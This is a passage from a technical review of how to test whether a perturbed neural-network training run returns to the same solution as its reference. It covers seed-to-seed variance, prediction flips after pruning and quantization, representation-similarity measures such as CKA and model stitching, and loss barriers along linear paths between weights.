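Except on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to classify, changing one bit at the start of training made two runs differ about as much as changing the starting weights and data order did. By the relative criterion, the perturbed runs did not return to the same solution. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, the same one-bit change altered no test predictions, and the weights stayed close to those of the unperturbed run throughout training. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

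Summers and Dinneen also trained copies identically at first, then let the randomness differ. Even after 50 of 500 epochs (passes through the data) of identical training, the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when the randomness differed from the start, and it shrank only gradually as the identical phase got longer. In a paired-run experiment that starts early in training, the final differences should therefore be close to the full baseline.

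For language models, the baseline also changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They calculated the average KL divergence between seeds at checkpoints up to step 128,000 and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, so the seeds differ little.
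- From step 16 to 256, the seeds become much more alike, because every model learns how common each token is and largely ignores context.
- From step 256 to 2,000, the seeds diverge sharply as the models start to use context, each in a somewhat different way.
- After step 2,000, the seeds slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

The smallest models barely reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they began. The loss fell steadily through all four phases, even while models trained from different seeds were diverging. So the models can all get closer to the true distribution of text while moving further from each other.

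Low KL divergence between two runs at step 256 is weak evidence that they reached the same solution, because at that step runs with any two seeds make similar predictions, having learned little beyond word frequencies. An experimenter who compares a perturbed run with its reference therefore needs a baseline from the same step, namely the KL divergence between runs with different seeds.

The final differences were also uneven across tokens. The seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they had started. An average over all tokens can therefore show close agreement even when the models disagree about the words that carry most of the content.

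### Whether the disagreement matters

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (also known as *Calibrated Chaos*) that disagreement between runs is a normal and harmless side effect of training. The paper reports 60,000 runs of one image classifier on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

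Jordan split the test images into two halves to find out whether the runs that scored highest were better networks. The top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan also used the full test set to estimate how much accuracy would vary between runs on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation was only 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the test set itself. Almost all of the apparent difference in quality was therefore luck with particular images.

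In these runs, a network's error on one image was also nearly independent of its error on another. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Both were classified correctly by 21.83% of the networks, close to the 21.97% expected if the two were independent. The chance correction uses a different kind of independence, between the errors of two networks across many images. Two networks' errors can still overlap heavily, because the same images are hard for both.

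Jiang and colleagues found that, on several image datasets, the disagreement rate between two runs was close to their test error, even when the runs had the same training data and differed only in starting weights or data order. For such pairs, the error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

The proposed explanation for why two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong is that a large collection of runs is calibrated, meaning that the share of runs that choose an answer matches how often that answer is right. Take images that 70% of runs call a cat and 30% call a dog. Two random runs disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If 70% of these images really are cats and the rest are dogs, a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. In general, if q_k is the share of runs that choose class k, the probabilities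 of disagreement and error both equal 1 − Σ q_k².

In the earlier two-class example with 90% accurate classifiers, ordinary re-runs that obey the rule would agree on 90% of items, for a chance-corrected score of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A perturbed run that scores 0.67 would agree with its reference more than an ordinary re-run would.

The equality between disagreement and error is approximate and can fail. In Summers and Dinneen's ImageNet runs, the error was about 28% and the disagreement 20.7%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, which is when an error estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires the correct labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

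The language-model results partly support the harmless view. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, many answers changed while accuracy barely changed, as Jordan's account would predict. Other parts of the account apply less well to language models. Jordan found that networks trained for only 4 epochs differed in real quality, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points, and Liu and colleagues' small models were also still in training. Fine-tuning can cause real differences too. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Each token in a generated text also depends on the ones before it, so the tokens are not separate test items with independent errors.

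Jordan's argument also concerns quality, so it doesn't support a claim that a perturbed run returned to the same predictions. If anything, it implies the opposite, because the runs are equally good but make different errors. Those differences don't matter to someone who just needs a good classifier, but they do matter to someone who has checked one network's individual answers and wants to rely on those checks after retraining.

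### Answers that change after pruning

Pruning is a large, deliberate perturbation that permanently sets many of a network's weights to zero. If training continues, the remaining weights can adapt, and the network often regains most of its lost accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined whether the individual predictions recover too. They gradually pruned image classifiers during training, using 30 networks for each level of pruning. For each test image, they compared the most common prediction among the 30 pruned networks with the most common prediction among 30 unpruned ones.

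| ImageNet weights removed | Accuracy | Images whose most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 |

Removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.22 points, a net loss of about 110 images out of 50,000, but changed the usual answer on 1,819 images. Hooker and colleagues counted more changed images, 2,019, after storing unpruned networks' weights in 16 bits, a very mild change that left accuracy at 76.65%. Much of the 1,819 may therefore be ordinary variation between two groups of 30 networks. The counts at 70% and 90% pruning are well above 2,019 and are better evidence that pruning has an effect.

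The images whose predictions changed were mostly hard to classify. Unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. They judged that 44% required a choice between very similar classes, again compared with 9% of other images. Pruning also affected classes unevenly. At 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes had changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

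Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found a similar pattern in large language models. They compressed finished models, mainly by storing numbers with fewer bits, and did not retrain them, so their results show the damage before any repair by training. Accuracy usually stayed within 1 point, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised this figure by a further 43% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

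*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) notes that the flip rate is the sum of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them. If 8% of answers go from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right, 15% have flipped but accuracy has fallen by only 1 percentage point.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though a wrong answer can change to several other options, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin between the model's best and second-best options, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Somewhat more than a third of the wrong answers that changed became right.

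Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are a warning sign of worse behaviour elsewhere. For their larger models, more flips on MMLU were associated with lower scores in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4. For the smaller models, the scores sometimes rose, which the researchers attributed to noise in the judging.

Later work suggests that the number of changed predictions is a poor guide to their effect on accuracy. Almeida Felicio compared two ways of pruning a 4-billion-parameter model. Both produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same disagreement rate, but one lowered GSM8K accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Disagreement measures how far a network is from its reference, but not whether the change helped or harmed it.

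Researchers have also started to subtract a baseline from counts of flipped predictions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, whose baseline is the number of flips that appear when they restart the same model, change its batch size or run it in different software. A similar correction would make Hooker and colleagues' counts easier to interpret.

### Inputs outside the test set

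These measures apply only to the tested inputs. When Liu and colleagues perturbed their small model at step 4,000, none of its answers to 200 PIQA questions changed. Even if those questions are a fair sample, the true rate of change could be as high as about 1.5%, because a sample of 200 would show no changes 5% of the time at that rate.

A larger sample narrows this range, but only for inputs of the same kind. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs, and their estimated true accuracy on similar photographs varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 points. On sketches of the same objects, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large. Two networks that look interchangeable on photographs may therefore differ noticeably on sketches.

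## Similarity of internal representations

Two networks that agree on every test input may still process those inputs differently, so experimenters also compare what happens inside them. For each input, every neuron in a layer outputs a number, its activation. The activations of a layer with p neurons therefore represent each input as a point in p-dimensional space. The layer's representation of a dataset is the arrangement of these points. To compare two networks, experimenters feed both the same n inputs (the probe set) and record one layer's activations in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

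Comparing X with Y entry by entry would run into permutation symmetry again, since reordering the neurons reorders the columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) avoids this by first comparing the inputs with each other within each network. It takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. The results form two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which don't change when the neurons are reordered and have the same size even if one layer is wider than the other.

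Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables match. In the usual linear version, experimenters first subtract each column's mean from X and Y, and then compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets this as the cosine of the angle between the two n × n tables, if each is treated as one long list of numbers. The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to an overall factor.

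Rotating or reflecting all the points, reordering the neurons, or multiplying every activation by the same constant leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching a single direction does not. Take a layer with two neurons and four inputs, which it places at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose a second network has the same layer with the first coordinate tripled. Then XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 18 and 2, and YᵀX has 6 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. So

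CKA = (6² + 2²) / (√(2² + 2²) · √(18² + 2²)) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78

Yet a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can undo the change by dividing its first weight by three, so the two networks could give identical outputs.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately kept this sensitivity to stretching. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent directions as inputs, which are common in wide layers. Gradient descent is also sensitive to stretching, and in linear models it learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. As with rescaled ReLU neurons, this is a good reason to count the stretch as a difference.

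Some experimenters report the angle itself, arccos(CKA), as Kwok and colleagues do for their perturbed runs. It is 0° for identical representations, 90° for a CKA of 0, and about 39° in the example. The angle spreads out high scores, since a CKA of 0.99 gives 8° and 0.999 gives 2.6°. It also behaves like a proper distance, which 1 − CKA does not. If a run moves 20° from its reference and then another 20° in the same direction, 1 − CKA is 0.06 for each step but 0.23 for the whole move, nearly twice the sum of the two steps.

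### Same accuracy, different representations

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether networks with different early training develop similar internal representations once they train on the same data. Each pair of networks started from identical weights. One network trained on handwritten digits 0–4 for ten epochs, then on 5–9 for ten epochs, and the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. The perturbation is the change in early training order rather than a direct change to the weights, and either network can serve as the reference.

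Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks had at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Within 10,000 updates, 16 of 20 pairs matched. Mutlu then calculated the CKA shortfall, which is 1 minus the average CKA over two layers. In the matched pairs, it averaged 0.139 (an angle of about 31°) and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. The matched networks disagreed on 3.06% of predictions.

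More training did not make the networks more similar. In five pairs trained for longer, the mean shortfall was 0.153 after 10,000 updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few to establish that the shortfall grows with training, but there was no sign of it shrinking. The result also held when both groups contained all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were rotated by 90°. All five of those pairs matched in accuracy, and their mean shortfall was 0.162.

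Mutlu also trained linear probes, new linear classifiers that take a frozen layer's activations as input. The probes' average accuracy differed between the two histories by 0.09 points with 500 labelled images per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. The layer therefore held nearly the same information about the digits in both networks, but arranged differently, and the arrangement mattered slightly when labels were scarce. Likewise, in the four-point example, a linear readout can recover everything from the stretched layer.

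A possible cause is that a ReLU neuron passes no gradient when its output is zero, so neurons that stop activating early may not recover. Mutlu repeated the long runs at a slightly lower learning rate with LeakyReLU, an activation that always passes at least a small gradient. The shortfall after 50,000 updates was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU at the same learning rate, and disagreement was 1.44% instead of 2.56%. All five pairs changed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant on conventional tests.

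The experiment has no re-run baseline for CKA, so there is no way to tell whether the shortfall of 0.139 is typical of any two runs or smaller than usual because the networks shared their starting weights. Differences in predictions are easier to compare with ordinary variation. In Summers and Dinneen's MNIST experiments, copies that differed in every source of randomness disagreed on only 0.56% of test images. The 3% disagreement rate here suggests that the reversed order had an effect beyond ordinary variation, although the networks and training settings were different.

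The evidence above comes from one small network and an easy dataset. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) provides related evidence from language models with 254 million parameters. One model started from random weights, and three others first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data (logical derivations, nested brackets, or simple procedures such as sorting). All four then trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Their final perplexities were within 1% of each other, but the middle layers of the model first trained on logical derivations had noticeably lower CKA with those of the randomly started model.

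In this case the models also differed in ability. The logic-trained model averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, while the bracket-trained model averaged 80.3% despite having the same perplexity. The randomly started model averaged 77.3%. Comparisons with the randomly started model somewhat favour early symbolic training, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with such training reached 80%. The four models never shared a checkpoint, so this is weaker evidence about perturbations than a paired-run experiment would be.

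### When the function fixes the representation

*Not all solutions are created equal* derives exactly how much the hidden representation can vary without changing the output in a network with two layers of weights and no activation function. The network's output is W₂W₁x and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but changes the hidden representation to QW₁x. Tripling a coordinate, as in the earlier example, is one such change.

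Many pairs of weights therefore reach the lowest possible training error. The analysis distinguishes four kinds of solution by what else they minimize. In the table, D holds the training inputs, one per column, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

| Solution | Also minimizes | Similarities between inputs in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
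| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁D‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

Any two minimum weight-norm solutions to the same task have a CKA of 1 on the training data, because their hidden layers differ only by a rotation or reflection. The same is true of any two minimum representation-norm solutions. But a minimum weight-norm solution and a minimum representation-norm solution can have a CKA below 1 even though they give the same outputs on the training data.

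Tolerance of noise in the weights determines the representation, whereas good accuracy on new data and tolerance of noise in the inputs do not, because they depend only on the product W₂W₁. Random noise added to W₂ multiplies the hidden activations W₁D, so large activations increase the error. Noise added to W₁ passes through W₂, so large weights in W₂ also increase it. With suitable scaling, the expected extra error is proportional to ‖W₁D‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant, and only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize it.

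This suggests one reason why Mutlu's networks stayed apart. If a perturbation moves a network along a family of solutions with equal loss, the gradient of the loss has no component along that family, so the loss does not push the network back. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, would push it back. In the four-point example, a network that outputs its input can have 1 and 1 on the diagonals of both W₁ and W₂, and its squared weights add up to 4. Tripling the first hidden coordinate and correcting for it in W₂ raises the sum to 11.1. Mutlu trained without weight decay. It is unclear whether adding it would have brought the networks back together, because they were not linear and may not have been on the same family of solutions.

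*Not all solutions are created equal* demonstrates the same freedom in a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. After training from small initial weights, the network had a representation that reflected the ten digit classes. An optimization procedure then rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. This shows that such a network can exist, but not that ordinary training would find it.

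Two networks may therefore compute the same function even when their CKA is low. Their functions may also differ despite a high CKA at one layer, because the layers after it may have changed.

### Where CKA is unreliable

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer has one direction with a standard deviation of 10 and ten more with a standard deviation of 1, all uncorrelated. If a perturbation removes all ten smaller directions, CKA with the original layer is still 100² / (100 · √(100² + 10)), or 0.9995. A network that uses those directions to tell classes apart would be badly damaged.

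In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those that varied least. The change measured by CKA exceeded the usual difference between two seeds only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

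An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, did better. It rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared distances that remain. It crossed its baseline after about 85% of the directions had been removed, when probe accuracy was 70%. A third measure, a weighted form of canonical correlation, crossed its baseline at about 55%, but it was too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the same layer in two differently seeded networks than between any two layers within one network.

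Ding and colleagues also checked whether larger differences in representation go with larger differences in behaviour. The two were correlated when the compared layers came from different depths. For CKA, the rank correlation with probe accuracy was about 0.9 in language models. The correlation was much weaker among networks that differed only in seed, which are the closest match to perturbed runs. It was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes when the behaviour was accuracy on corrupted images, and between 0.03 and 0.24 for all three measures on two language stress tests. It was higher in one set of fine-tuned language models, at 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. The difference between two runs' representations is therefore often a poor guide to how differently they will behave on unusual inputs.

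A few unusual inputs can also control the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when two representations are identical except that one point moves further and further away. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x̂‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √r

where x̂ is the original position of the moved point and r is the effective number of dimensions in which the points vary. With 10,000 inputs, r = 100 and a point that started at an average distance from the center, the limit is about 0.001. In a real classifier, the point had to move very far for this to happen. Moving a whole class had a similar effect at shorter distances, even though one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy.

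Outliers can also raise CKA. Davari and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues traced very high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. If both runs place the same few inputs far from the rest, CKA will be high no matter how differently they arrange the other inputs.

Davari and colleagues also trained a classifier to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, including a Christmas tree and a sword. Its accuracy was 85.9% before this training and 85.3–85.7% afterwards. This shows that CKA is only loosely tied to accuracy, but it doesn't show how often CKA is misleading in practice, because nobody optimizes for it in an ordinary perturbation experiment. They say that the troublesome changes may never arise in many applications.

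CKA scores also depend on the number of inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when the neurons far outnumber the inputs. An approximation quoted in the paper reduces to p/(p + n + 1) for two random layers of p neurons each, tested on n inputs. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 neurons would score about 0.91 on 100 inputs, 0.50 on 1,000 and 0.09 on 10,000. Much of the excess comes from the diagonals of the n × n tables, which compare each input with itself. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and stayed near zero on random data. Mutlu used 2,000 images and layers of 64 and 128 neurons, for which the formula gives at most 0.06, so this bias is probably not important there.

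Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the inputs of one network as a control, which should remove any real match. Larger probe sets also help. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images. Storing that many activations takes a lot of memory, so *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) estimates CKA from small batches of inputs.

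Results also depend on the layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers learn similar representations even on different datasets, while later layers do not. Davari and colleagues measured fairly high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained to memorize random labels and an untrained one, although the networks' filters looked very different. High similarity in an early layer is therefore weak evidence of a return. An experimenter who picks the layer after seeing the scores can support either conclusion.

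### Connecting two networks with a stitch

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter takes the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small linear layer, called the stitch, to connect them. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, the two representations count as compatible. A stitch can rescale individual directions, so it would connect the two networks in the four-point example perfectly, even though their CKA is 0.78.

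*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) argues that stitching is a better tool than scores such as CKA because it measures what another network can do with a representation. The stitch has very little capacity, so in principle it can align two representations but not solve the task by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by showing that the similarity of the n × n tables can bound the error after stitching.

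*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed that stitching can succeed between networks that use quite different information. They trained one network to classify images by background colour and another by the shape of a digit. They then trained the stitch on images in which colour and digit always went together. The combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

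The colour network might have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched a network trained on plain coloured images into one trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images. The combined network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Stitching still worked when they replaced the first network's activations with ten clusters of random noise, one per class.

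The likely explanation is that a linear map can usually move ten well-separated clusters to positions that the second network classifies correctly. If so, a successful stitch shows only that the first network separates the classes, which any accurate classifier does. *Model Stitching* (2023) had already found that later layers could often be stitched into much earlier ones, and described this as unexpected given the standard view that networks discard detail layer by layer.

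One stricter version of the test, direct matching, requires the stitch to reproduce B's own activations for each input, not just lead to the right label. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, consider this too strict because it also penalizes differences that B's later layers would ignore. They propose training the stitch on a substitute for each training image, with B's own responses as the target, and testing it on ordinary images. To make a substitute, they start from random noise and adjust it until the early part of A represents it almost exactly as it represents the image.

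If A and B ignore the same differences between images, B responds to a substitute much as it does to the original image, and the stitch works. If A responds only to colour, a substitute only needs the right colour, so B detects no digit in it and the stitch learns the wrong connection. In tests with an 18-layer image classifier, this method distinguished networks that relied on different cues, which ordinary stitching had rated as similar.

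Like matching loss, ordinary stitching is a weak test of whether a perturbed run returned to the same solution, because a fresh run would often pass. Several studies have successfully stitched networks trained from different starting weights. A paired-run experiment permits a much stricter test, because both copies start with the same neurons in the same order. The experimenter can connect the first layers of the perturbed run directly to the last layers of the reference, without a stitch. If accuracy holds up, the neurons have probably kept their roles. Failure is harder to interpret, since some neurons may only have swapped places or changed scale.

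### Choosing a threshold

No single CKA threshold can establish that a run returned to the same solution, because the score depends on the layer, its width, the probe set and the number of inputs. A CKA of 0.9 could be remarkably high for one layer but lower than the score between two runs trained from different seeds for another.

The perturbed run's CKA should clearly exceed the re-run baseline, measured at the same layer with the same inputs. Passing this test is not enough, because the damaged BERT layer lost 17 points of probe accuracy before its CKA distance from the original exceeded that of a fresh seed. An experimenter should also check the Procrustes distance and the accuracy of linear probes.

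The fraction of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the perturbed run has closed depends on the scale. If different seeds have a CKA of 0.80 and the perturbed run has 0.95, it has closed 75% of the gap in CKA but only 51% of the gap in angle. Reporting the two raw scores avoids this problem.

A required probe accuracy is an absolute target, while closeness in CKA is a relative one. Mutlu's networks had nearly equal probe accuracy, so the early training order hardly mattered by the absolute standard. None of the 16 matched pairs reached an average CKA of 0.90, and only a comparison with runs from fresh seeds could show whether the pairs were still more alike than unrelated runs.

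## Linear connectivity between the two sets of weights

Experimenters can also compare the two networks' weights directly. The distance between the weights is easy to compute, but reordering or rescaling a network's neurons changes the distance without changing the function the network computes. Distance also has no natural scale, because moving the weights by a given amount may hardly affect the loss in one direction and raise it sharply in another.

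Measuring the loss of networks along the straight line between the two sets of weights is usually more informative. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the two runs ended in the same low region of the loss surface, judging by that line alone. If the loss rises in the middle, a region of higher loss separates them on that line.

### Computing the loss barrier

Write θ_ref for the final weights of the reference run and θ_pert for those of the perturbed run. The network a fraction α of the way from the first to the second has weights

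θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_ref + α · θ_pert

Each weight in this network is a weighted average of the two corresponding weights. The experimenter evaluates the loss L at evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1, takes the highest value, and subtracts the average of the two end points:

B = max_α L(θ_α) − ½ · [L(θ_ref) + L(θ_pert)]

The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line between the two sets of weights, minus the average of the losses at its two ends. If the reference has a loss of 3.50, the perturbed run has 3.52, and the highest loss on the line is 3.90, the barrier is 0.39. The intermediate networks need no training, so evaluating each one takes only one pass over the test data.

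The formula can give a barrier where there is no ridge. If the loss rises steadily from 3.50 at one end to 3.60 at the other, the highest value is 3.60 and B is 0.05. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, avoid this by subtracting (1 − α) · L(θ_ref) + α · L(θ_pert) from the loss at each point, which gives zero in this case. The choice of formula matters when the tolerance is tight and the perturbed run finishes slightly worse than its reference.

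### Branching a run at different steps

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used the barrier to find out when training settles into one region. In this older version of the paired-run experiment, they trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random image distortions.

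They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, at 30 evenly spaced points, and averaged nine comparisons for each k. They called the network at step k stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. The margin allowed for noise and was similar to the increases in error that earlier researchers had found along curved low-loss paths.

When the two copies split at step 0, with identical initial weights, only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits called LeNet, was stable. For all the others, the error partway along the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier was smaller when the copies split later. It fell below the threshold when they split after about 3% of training for ResNet-20, a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

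A later split also gives the copies fewer steps to separate, and this alone could have lowered the barrier. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies for the full number of steps after the split, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the main experiment, so they depended on the state of the network at step k rather than on the number of steps left. The researchers ran this control only on the two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

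With the barrier as d and 2 percentage points as ε, training is therefore robustly convergent only after an early phase. The perturbation is stronger than the one Kwok and colleagues use, because the data order differs for the rest of the run, whereas they make a single small change to the weights. The test is also harder to pass than a test of matching loss. A fresh run would almost certainly fail it in the larger networks, because even copies with the same starting weights failed.

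The point at which a network becomes stable depends on the data used to measure the error. When error was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than it did on the test images, and Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, did not become stable at any split point tested. Stability also does not mean that the runs behave identically. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, copies that shared the first 10% of training still had almost the full spread in final accuracy. Their experiments used different networks, but 10% is well past the point at which ResNet-20 became stable.

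### Identical functions with a barrier between them

A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they compute different functions. Take a network with two ReLU neurons,

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

which outputs x for every input. The first neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Swapping the neurons gives a network whose first neuron has −1 and −1 and whose second has 1 and 1. The function is the same, but all four weights have changed sign.

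Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero, so the output is zero. More generally, the network a fraction α along the line outputs (1 − 2α)² · x. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the target is x, the mean squared loss rises from 0 at one end to 1 at the midpoint, then falls to 0 at the other. The two networks agree on every input, but the loss barrier between them is 1, the same as the loss of a network that has learned nothing.

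Rescaling a ReLU neuron has a similar effect. The neuron from the first section, with weights 3 and 2, computes the same function as one with weights 6 and 1. The midpoint has weights 4.5 and 1.5, whose product is 6.75 instead of 6, so its output is 12.5% too large.

In a paired-run experiment, both copies start with the same neurons in the same order, so neurons can swap places only during training. A low barrier then suggests that most neurons kept their roles. A high barrier could mean either that the perturbed run reached a different kind of solution or that it reached the same one with some neurons swapped.

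### Matching neurons first

One way to separate these two cases is to reorder the neurons of one network before drawing the line. For a single layer, the experimenter measures the mismatch between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other, for example as the squared difference between their weights. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total mismatch. In the two-neuron example, the mismatch is 8 per neuron if the neurons stay in place and 0 if they are swapped, so the algorithm swaps them and the barrier disappears.

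Deeper networks are harder to align because reordering the units in one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next. The best pairing in one layer therefore depends on the pairings in neighbouring layers, and practical methods can stop at a combination that is not the best.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that any two networks produced by ordinary training probably have no barrier between them after suitable reordering. They called the conjecture bold, and their extensive experiments did not refute it. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three matching algorithms and used them to connect two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier, which nobody had done before.

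The result depends heavily on width, the number of neurons in each layer. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Git Re-Basin* demonstration needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than the usual version. In its own experiments with ResNet-20, the barriers stayed large after matching at both the normal width and twice that width. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network, and found mathematically that the barrier after matching follows a double-descent curve: as the network gets wider, it falls, rises and falls again.

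Matching networks two at a time also falls short of the conjecture. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that existing evidence mostly concerns pairs, and each pair may need its own reordering. The stronger claim is that one reordering of a network connects it to all the others at once. The paper found only early signs of this, as barriers among three networks shrank with increasing width. But it found that a single reordering could align two whole training runs, with low barriers between their networks at each step. This suggests that the correspondence between the neurons of two runs can last through training.

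If the conjecture holds, a low barrier after matching can't show that a run returned to the same solution, because a fresh run with a new seed would also have one. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two known ways to obtain linearly connected networks: branching from a shared early checkpoint and permuting neurons. Only the first depends on shared history. The barrier without matching is therefore the more discriminating test for a perturbed run. If a run fails that test but matching removes the barrier, the neurons had probably changed places.

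### Why a failed match is inconclusive

A barrier can remain after matching even if the runs reached the same solution. The algorithm may have missed a better pairing, or the averaged network may fail for a reason that has little to do with how similar the two solutions are.

*REPAIR* (2022) calls this problem variance collapse. In the first layer, the input to a neuron at the midpoint is the average of the inputs to the two matched neurons. If these inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.6, their average has only (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, of that variance, because part of the variation cancels. The variance can shrink further in each later layer, until the network performs poorly even though the neurons match reasonably well.

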